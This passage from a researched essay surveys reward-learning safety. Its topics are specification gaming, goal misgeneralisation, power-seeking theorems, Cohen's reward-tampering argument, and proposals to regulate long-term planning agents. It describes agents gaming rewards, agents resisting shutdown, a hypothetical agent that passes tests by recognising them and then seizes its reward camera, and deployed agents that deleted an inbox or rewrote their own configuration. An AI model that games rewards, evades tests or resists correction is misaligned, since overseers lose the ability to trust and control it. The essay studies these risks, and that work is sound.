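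He therefore takes the apparent niceness of today's chatbots as some evidence that they are safe, because they inherit much of their behaviour from human text. He would not trust an agent trained mainly on grounded rewards in the same way, and says it would almost certainly be faking its kindness unless someone invented a better reward. Training language models more heavily on results could reduce how much of their behaviour comes from human text.

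Byrnes has good grounds for saying that nobody has shown a reward to be safe for such an agent. Silver and Sutton's proposal is an untested sketch, and Silver said in a podcast that he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes's near-certainty that the agent would be callous is harder to support, since nobody has built one. That conclusion depends on the assumptions that no mixture of measured signals and human feedback could make the agent really care about people, and that it would become skilled enough to evade correction before anyone discovered the problem. Experiments have produced game agents that cheat or learn the wrong goal, but those agents were far too weak to test the second assumption.

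Sutton asked in a talk why people already feel threatened by AIs that don't exist. Byrnes answered that Sutton's essay predicts the abilities of future agents from their algorithms, and that people can reason about their motives in the same way. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, since evolution found one that makes many people compassionate, and he is looking for one.

### Ineffable Intelligence

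Silver has since left DeepMind to build a system of this kind at his London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company was formed in November 2025, and Fortune (2026) found from official filings that he became a director in January 2026. He says the company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

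The company had the money to try by April, when it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round in European history. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that four more former DeepMind researchers had joined. They include Lasse Espeholt, who was lead author on the IMPALA paper, and Junhyuk Oh, who worked on a StarCraft-playing system and will run reinforcement learning at the company.

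Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invested in Ineffable Intelligence, calls the planned system a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin write that it will learn everything from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. This goes further than AlphaProof, which started from human proofs. The system would also lack the human text that Byrnes credits for the decent behaviour of chatbots, so its conduct would depend much more on its rewards. The funding and hiring make the dispute over rewards less hypothetical, though they are not evidence that the method will work.

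### Agents that keep producing something new

Byrnes worries about agents that pursue a reward too well, while Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about agents that have no fixed reward to pursue. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, their paper, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. It is about "open-ended" systems, which produce new things indefinitely, such as scientific ideas, programs or game worlds.

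It defines such a system by how well an observer can predict it. Let $e(s,u)$ be the average error of an observer who watches until time $s$ and then predicts the system's output at a later time $u$. An open-ended system has two properties:

$$\text{novelty: for all } s<u \text{ there is a } v>u \text{ with } e(s,v) > e(s,u)$$

$$\text{learnability: for all } s<u<v,\quad e(u,v) < e(s,v)$$

If a program keeps inventing games, someone who stops watching after the first hundred can guess what the next one will be like but will be badly wrong about some later ones. Someone who keeps watching predicts them better. Television static doesn't become more predictable in this way, since hours of watching it don't help anyone predict the next flicker.

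Sheth and colleagues argue that no test can establish whether an open-ended system is safe, because the system will later do things unlike anything in the test. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they say, the reward is fixed, so observers at least know that high-scoring behaviour is more likely than low-scoring behaviour. On this view, an agent with a fixed reward is harder to predict than a text predictor but easier to predict than an open-ended system. XLand falls somewhere between the fixed-reward agent and the open-ended system, because its program kept generating new tasks but always scored them with the same kind of formula.

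The argument relies heavily on its definition, which requires a system to keep surprising its observer. Such a system is unpredictable, but a surprising poem or puzzle does no harm. To show danger, Sheth and colleagues need evidence that some of the surprises would be harmful, and their examples come from language agents that only partly fit the definition. One agent was managing a user's email when its software condensed its memory and dropped an instruction to ask before acting. It began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and two weeks passed before anyone noticed the change in its behaviour. Both failures show how an agent can lose or rewrite its own constraints during long use, whether or not it is searching for anything new.

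Sheth and colleagues recommend monitoring that continues after release, with lightweight automatic checks on everything and closer review of anything suspicious. Developers could also keep exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, or limit how much each new product may differ from the last. These measures involve a trade-off, because Sheth and colleagues believe that speed, novelty and safety can't all be maximised together. They would accept more risk in art and games than in medicine or robotics. They don't call for a general halt to the research, and they note that its methods can also help with safety, for instance by generating unusual tests that expose a model's weaknesses.

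## Game agents that learned the wrong goal

Byrnes and porby were arguing about agents that nobody had built, but much weaker game agents have already pursued things their designers did not want. Researchers distinguish two causes. In specification gaming, the reward is wrong, and the agent earns a lot of it in an unintended way. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the agent learns an unintended goal that earned the same reward in training. When conditions change, it still pursues that goal competently, but its reward falls. Bengio and colleagues point out that one system can have both faults.

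### Rewards with loopholes

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course, with no direct reward for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

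Circling the lagoon was the best policy for the reward the agent was given. As a made-up example, suppose a full run of the course hits 30 targets worth 1 point each and takes as long as 12 circles of the lagoon. If each circle earns 3 points, circling earns 36 points in the time that racing earns 30. A better learning algorithm would not fix this, because circling would still earn more reward than finishing the race.

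Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, blame poorly designed reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to the outcome. Shaping can change the best policy unless it has a particular form, called potential-based. In that form, the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ depends on a measure of progress $\Phi$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

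With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), a boat that returns to its starting point loses as much reward as it gained, so a lap of the lagoon gives no net reward, but the targets in CoastRunners gave reward on every lap.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. In one, a simulated robot had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Rewards based on human judgement can have loopholes too. An agent learning from people's feedback to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding it.

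Other loopholes come from faulty software. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post about the collection, describes an agent playing inside a learned world model where monsters shoot fireballs. In some runs, the agent moved in ways that kept the monsters from ever firing, and it could make a fireball disappear as it formed. It was exploiting its world model's mistakes, which is the risk that Dreamer 4's training guards against.

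In *Back to Basics* (2018), a network playing the Atari game Q*bert found a bug in the game and averaged about 263,000 points, while other networks trained by the same method averaged less than 17,000. But it failed to exploit the bug in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. At that rate, someone who watched five games would have about a one-in-five chance of never seeing the bug.

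Whether such behaviour is a fault depends on what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues put AlphaGo's 37th move and the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum, because both are unexpected ways to earn reward. They expect specifying rewards correctly to matter more as algorithms improve, since a stronger learner can find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that loopholes are hard to exclude in principle. Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, two rewards that rank policies differently are always hackable unless one of them is constant. But the proof shows only that a bad policy exists, and training may never find it. Also, some pairs of rewards that rank policies differently are not hackable when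 the agent has only a limited set of policies.

OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, because most people try to finish the race. Training by imitation has a clear advantage over training by reward here, since it teaches the agent to stay in the lagoon only if the recorded players did. The advantage is much less clear for goal misgeneralisation.

### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin against a wall at the far right, then tested them on new levels with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally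 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a simple program that always moved right and sometimes jumped. The program succeeded that often because the coin is frequently on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small lead came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

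Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible, and their agent missed the coin less often than this policy would. The agent may therefore have kept a weak attraction to the coin, although their other tests found little sign of it. Its value function gave high values to the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to those values.

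The policy and the value function had also learned different goals. The policy favoured moving right, while the value function favoured being at the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the value estimate was highest just before it, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A player that ignored the coin but completed every level would still collect it in all the ordinary levels and, going by Armstrong and colleagues' baseline, in about half of the others. That is about 99% of levels overall, so a difference of about 1% in reward was enough to change what the agent learned.

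The same team found similar failures in other games:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.
- An agent that earned reward only for opening chests had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display.

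To separate these failures from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One is a mixture of players with various goals, and the other is a mixture of fixed rules that respond only to what is directly ahead. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and

$$p_{\text{goal}}(\tau) > p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)$$

In a simple grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a player heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 0.07 that a player wandering at random was. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. This hardly matters for CoinRun, but it would matter in a task where pursuing the wrong goal still earns a moderate score.

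### The misleading partner and other DeepMind cases

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task. In its main example, an agent in a 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that visited them in the right order, so it learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

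The DeepMind researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and losing points, even though its input included its past reward. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost few points.

The comparison shows that competence can make a failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about agents that plan. If such an agent has learned a biased estimate of reward, a more accurate world model lets it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

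In two of Shah and colleagues' other cases, agents changed their own surroundings. In one, the agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

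The other agent earned reward for cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While it was still clumsy, cutting faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some. In a version where the trees could die out, it cut them to extinction.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur without training by reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown letters before doing a sum. When then given 6 + 2 to evaluate, Gopher asked what 6 was. All ten examples had fit the rule of asking a question first. CoinRun, a case of goal misgeneralisation, is therefore weaker evidence than CoastRunners that reward is riskier than imitation.

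The DeepMind researchers also imagine a far more capable system that has learned to get people to accept its code, rather than to write good code, and that hides its plans from its overseers. They consider that specific story quite implausible. None of the game agents did anything like it, and their inputs were game images, grids and scores, which gave them no information about their designers or the possibility of retraining. The experiments show that an agent can stay competent while its goal shifts, but they could not have revealed deception or resistance to correction.

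These examples also don't show how common the problem is, because Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of theirs, though they found the misleading-partner case in an existing agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to illustrate goal misgeneralisation.

### Finding a goal inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse networks, which had 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. The researchers tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three measures of distance. The mouse was more likely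 to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path to it. The network had therefore learned at least two goals, and the maze influenced which one it pursued.

Partway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, which are grids of numbers whose positions correspond to places in the maze. Eleven of these channels tracked the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

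The researchers could also steer the mouse by raising one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked best for places near the mouse's usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

A broader edit used the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the mouse largely ignore the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse seek cheese more. These edits are good evidence that the network's record of the cheese affects its choices, though the researchers' control was incomplete.

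*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* proposes that identifying a network's goal directly could help developers detect and correct misgeneralisation. CoinRun shows a limit to this idea, because the agent's internal state seemed not to represent the coin at all. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved its results, but when requests were triggered by its internal state, they came only after mistakes had happened. The mouse had needed to find cheese within a small area, whereas the CoinRun agent could earn full reward without ever locating the coin. This difference probably explains why the mouse's network had a goal to edit and the CoinRun agent's did not.

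### Causes and remedies

Several goals can fit the same training, so the result depends partly on which features a network learns most easily. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours. Most trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then offered them pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and gave each object a score $v$ that predicts the agent's choices:

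$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

If object A scores 2 and object B scores 1, the agent is expected to choose A about 73% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of pairs not used to calculate them, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained directly.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result, so the preferred feature seems to depend on the details of the task. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the agent learned less about the new feature. Using a model that tracks ten numbers per agent, Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history alone. They used one type of network in small mazes and trained each agent only once, but their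 results suggest that correcting a goal late in training may leave part of the old goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, focus on how often training includes levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner still succeeds in 99%, and training may stop there. The researchers therefore use regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return the policy $\pi$ gets:

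$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

The corner-seeking mouse has no regret in ordinary mazes but high regret in unusual ones. A program that picks training levels for high regret will therefore keep choosing unusual mazes until the mouse learns to find the cheese. The researchers proved that a policy whose worst regret is close to the minimum cannot misgeneralise badly on any mix of levels from the same set, provided the policy can see the full level.

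In practice, the methods only approximate this. Random level selection worked only when distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in two games and 1% in a third. The best regret-based method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it used a program that calculated the best possible return exactly. When it had to estimate that return from past play, it did worse than random selection in the game with keys and chests.

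Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their company's proprietary method used 50 new CoinRun levels, without any reward, to produce two possible goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. After a person chose the coin, further training raised the success rate to 71.70%. An agent that pursued both goals, without a person choosing between them, reached 65.42%.

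*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an estimator to agents that plan by proposing their own targets. The estimator can reject targets the agent cannot reach. This would not have helped in CoinRun, where the wrong goal, the end of the level, was easy to reach.

### Whether varied training reduces the problem or hides it

CoinRun's 100,000 levels were varied, and Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent needs such variety to become competent in new levels. But the coin's position never varied, so a million more levels of the same kind would have left the goal just as ambiguous. Adding levels like these hides the problem, because the agent gets better at the game and passes every test that uses the same kind of level.

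Generalist training can do better if it varies the goal as well as the surroundings. XLand's agents received a different goal in each task, so they could not succeed by always going to the same place. Training can still go wrong if another relevant feature stays fixed. For the agent with the misleading partner, the order of the spheres changed constantly, but the partner in training was never wrong. Training with less reliable partners might fix that fault, but Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate every relevant feature that stays fixed. Their example is a scheduling assistant that learns to book restaurants before a pandemic and keeps booking them after it begins.

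Regret-based selection could help generalist agents make better use of varied tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version of prioritised level replay, which DeepMind had already used to train AdA. The method can find a rare level that exposes the wrong goal and repeat it many times, but only if the task generator produces one.

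## Long-term planning, power and control of the reward

The CoinRun agent that ignored its coin did no harm, because its wrong goal could affect only its route through one level. Many AI safety writers expect the same kind of mistake to be far worse in an agent that acts in the real world and plans far ahead. Whatever its final goal, such an agent could usually achieve more of it by gathering resources and stopping people from switching it off. Researchers call these instrumental goals, because the agent pursues them as means to its final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones, a claim known as instrumental convergence. In Atari games, for example, staying alive helps both a player who wants to finish the game and one who only wants to see new screens.

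Sceptics have replied that this projects human ambition onto machines. The dispute went on for years without any mathematics to test it against.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions would be best under most of the rewards an agent might have. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to one room, and the right corridor leads to three, of which the agent can pick one. It then stays in its room forever and collects that room's reward at every step. A program draws a random reward between 0 and 1 for each room and each corridor.

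An agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward will head for the best of the four rooms. Each room is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right, so going right is the better choice three times in four.

This depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If $c$ is a corridor's reward and $x$ a room's, the discounted returns of the two routes are

$$G_{\text{left}} = c_L + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,x_1, \qquad G_{\text{right}} = c_R + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max(x_2, x_3, x_4)$$

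With a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0, only the corridors count, and going right is better half the time. It is better 67.5% of the time with $\gamma = 0.5$, and this share approaches 75% as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The preference for the side with more options comes entirely from counting rewards after the next step.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible rewards, of the best future the agent could reach from there:

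$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy for reward $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. The left corridor has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw, and the right corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

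The theorems do not need random rewards. There are 24 ways to assign any four different numbers to the rooms, and the highest number is on the right in 18 of them. More generally, whenever a reward favours the smaller set of outcomes, swapping its numbers between matching outcomes produces a reward that favours the larger set. So whatever numbers the designer starts with, at least as many of their arrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one.

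The result holds under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent can see the full state.
- The agent follows the best possible policy for its reward.
- The larger set of final outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes.
- The agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for every discount rate, but it needs symmetries that few environments have.

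In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state that it never leaves, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Avoiding immediate death is therefore best under most rewards, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's usual score. Being switched off similarly limits the outcomes an agent can reach, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could.

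In the theorem, "most rewards" means most possible rewards, and designers do not choose rewards at random. Someone could reward an agent for being switched off, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suspect that it is hard to write good rewards that do not create bad incentives to seek power. They also had no formal account of when an agent that gains power takes it from others. An action that leads to more power is also not always the best one for most rewards. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first action is best for only a third of random rewards.

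In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the theorem's requirement that agents be optimal, which trained networks rarely are. Their version covers decision rules with an adjustable setting that can redirect them from one outcome to another. One example rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule isn't intelligent and has no reward, but five of its six settings lead to B. If B stands for a larger set of outcomes, such as all those open to a living Pac-Man, most settings keep the player alive. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that picks A at every setting.

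The extension shows that the tendency doesn't depend on perfect play. But it still counts settings equally, so it can't predict what a network will do after developers train it to accept being switched off.

### How much follows from instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to examine the same claim. Gallow imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more options open for later. But Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that these three biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

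*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that agents have reason to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to take the means to any of its goals, because it no longer has the one it abandoned. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring about planning programs, which compare futures by their current goal. A search like MuZero's would give a low score to any future in which the agent stopped pursuing reward, provided its model predicted that future correctly.

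*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the argument needs a definition of "promoting" a goal, and finds that the leading definitions don't support the version in which AI is dangerous. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI system might want power, but observe that wanting some power is different from wanting it enough to kill everyone. States also seek power, but they don't usually obliterate all their rivals, perhaps partly because they care a little about the people in those rival states.

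The theorems and the objections to them are largely compatible. For most goals, an agent that plans far ahead has some reason to keep its options open. How far it would go to do so depends on what else it values, what it can do and who might stop it, and the theorems leave out all of these factors.

### Taking control of the reward

Sutton and Barto's textbook treats the reward calculation as outside the agent's control. In the real world, however, an agent might interfere with the cameras, cables and computers that deliver its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether sufficiently capable agents would always find such a shortcut. An agent could alter the program that calculates its reward or feed that program false information. The boat in the CoastRunners lagoon, by contrast, exploited a badly chosen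 score without tampering with the scoring system.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with the provision of its reward. Cohen explained their thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The box solves the problem of deciding what to reward, so the designers only have to deliver that reward to the agent.

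All the agent's experience so far fits two explanations of its reward. The reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. To test them, the agent could hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and its reward would then equal the number on the paper.

The argument that an agent would run this test and act on the result rests on six assumptions:

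1. **The agent can form hypotheses about its world at least as well as a person can.** Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what earns reward in each new game.
2. **It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.** It would skip a test if one explanation were a billion times likelier than the other and it cared about only five more rewards. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent, which judges actions by the worst plausible case, to break this assumption.
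3. **It has no strong initial bias against the camera explanation.** A chess program probably would have one, since "winning at chess earns reward" is much simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer that simulates chess. An agent that does varied work in the real world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway.
4. **The test is cheap.** Cohen thinks a brilliant agent could usually find an inexpensive experiment.
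5. **Taking control of the reward is possible.** If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent with enough kinds of action could probably manage it.
6. **An advanced agent can beat weaker opponents when winning is possible.** The opponents here are people who want to keep control of the camera and the infrastructure around it.

A made-up calculation shows why long-term planning matters to the second and fourth assumptions. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 points per step, a covered camera would earn 1, and the agent gives the camera explanation a 10% chance. If it has $N$ steps left and could certainly cover the camera, the expected gain from testing is

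$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.6) \times N = 0.04N$$

A test that loses the agent 1 point is worth running only if more than 25 steps remain, so an agent that maximizes only its next ten rewards would leave the camera alone.

An agent with a long horizon would also have an incentive to keep the camera covered. That would mean stopping people who might remove the paper, and then guarding against ever smaller risks, such as a comet in Cohen's example. Cutting the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million still raises the expected total, and the objective gives the agent no reason to use the energy for people instead. Protecting the reward in this way could end in human extinction.

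One of the interviewers proposed covering the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could learn a slightly longer explanation, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has marked it as false. Enough such examples might make the explanation too complicated for the agent to give it much weight, and he encouraged people to study this.

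The argument's assumptions are unusually clear, and game agents do not meet all of them. MuZero playing chess does not meet the third, and an XLand agent has no action that could reach the program that scores it. For real-world agents, the argument depends mostly on the last two assumptions, which describe abilities well beyond a person's. Cohen says that human-level AI would not pose this risk directly. In a prize essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he added up generous estimates for every route to survival and reached 61%, leaving at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. These estimates are his personal judgements about laws, companies and future designs, so they are much less secure than the reasoning about the camera.

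### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner, who led the work on power-seeking, rejects the idea that training by reward naturally produces an agent that wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he points out that in a policy-gradient method, reward affects the network only by updating its weights. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. Training strengthens whatever internal process chose the action, and that process might be about coins, walls or pizza rather than reward. Turner proposes a test in which the agent must choose between getting reward without eating pizza and eating pizza without getting reward. An agent that reliably takes the reward is a "reward optimizer", even if it has no explicit idea of reward.

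The CoinRun agent's behavior supports his view. Past rewards had trained the agent to run to the end wall, and it showed no sign of looking for new rewards.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the view of Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. MuZero is the obvious example. If its model learned that covering a camera produced high rewards, its search would favour doing so.

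Cohen answers by returning to the series of unfamiliar games. To master each one in 50 attempts, a policy has to treat reward as evidence of success, find out which actions cause the reward and then take them. He regards this as deliberately seeking reward. His opponents said that people approach a new game with expectations about what counts as success and revise them as they play. Cohen thinks this describes the same behaviour in different words. He also argues that people are a poor guide to reward-trained machines because many human drives are innate.

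AdA, the later XLand agent, uses its rewards to work out a task's hidden rules, which is roughly what Cohen describes. But in XLand the reward always matches the task, so AdA's training never showed whether it would prefer the reward or the completed task if the two differed. Cohen expects an agent that has learned to chase reward in new games to do the same elsewhere, because the strategy would work there too. Under Turner's argument, there is no reason to expect this unless training has reinforced it.

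Turner is right that using reward does not by itself make an agent seek reward. Cohen's case is stronger for an agent that plans with a learned model and has to work out what to do from the rewards it receives while operating. The disagreement also matters less for safety than it first appears, because an agent that has learned to want something other than reward, as in goal misgeneralisation, could still benefit from resources and from staying switched on if it planned far enough ahead. It would just have no special interest in the camera.

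### A proposed ban on some planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) turned the argument into a policy proposal. Cohen and Kolt's co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The paper defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the main example, but algorithms built by other methods can also qualify.

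Proponents of the argument single out these agents for two reasons. An agent that maximises its reward over a long period gains from removing anyone who might withhold that reward. Testing is also unlikely to reveal the danger in a very capable agent. A realistic test of whether it would escape human control has to give it a chance to escape, and an agent that recognises a fake test can behave well until it passes. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that an agent might act harmlessly until a set date, by which time it would already be in use.

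The core proposal of *Regulating advanced artificial agents* is to bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and have governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. An abstract of the paper also mentions mandatory reporting. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen suggested that officials could decide which agents were too capable by listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the computing power and training required to produce them. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt, however large, because he expects them to behave much as humans do. He would relax the ban if researchers found a way to show that an advanced planner was safe.

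The definition clearly separates MuZero from a text predictor, but current AI systems are harder to classify. Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning. A language agent moves closer to the banned category as it gets more reward training, and the definition doesn't say how much of its planning has to come from design. It does at least regulate what a system does with a goal. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes a related test based on how far an agent operates without human involvement.

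The major legislation uses other criteria. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with mass casualties and damage of half a billion dollars or more, and Cohen said the bill was not really about loss of control. The EU's AI Act and SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, identify the most powerful models largely by the computing power used in training. A computing threshold does not distinguish a large text predictor from a large planner, and it could miss a small but capable planner.

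### An AI system without goals

Bengio would prefer to build powerful AI that isn't an agent, which he and his colleagues call Scientist AI. One part would propose theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system would consider several theories and express its uncertainty instead of committing to one. It would have no lasting goals and would not choose actions.

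In a talk published as *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio suggested using such systems as guardrails for ordinary agents. For example, an agent that manages a company's files might propose running a clean-up program. If the Scientist AI estimates a 4% chance that the program will destroy something important, and the company's limit is 1%, the software blocks the action. The agent still does the planning, but a system with no stake in the outcome evaluates the plan.

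One critic doubted that the distinction would hold. A network that classifies chess moves as good or bad becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest, with no change to the network. The critic also doubted that a system able to generate hypotheses about the world would have no awareness of its own situation.

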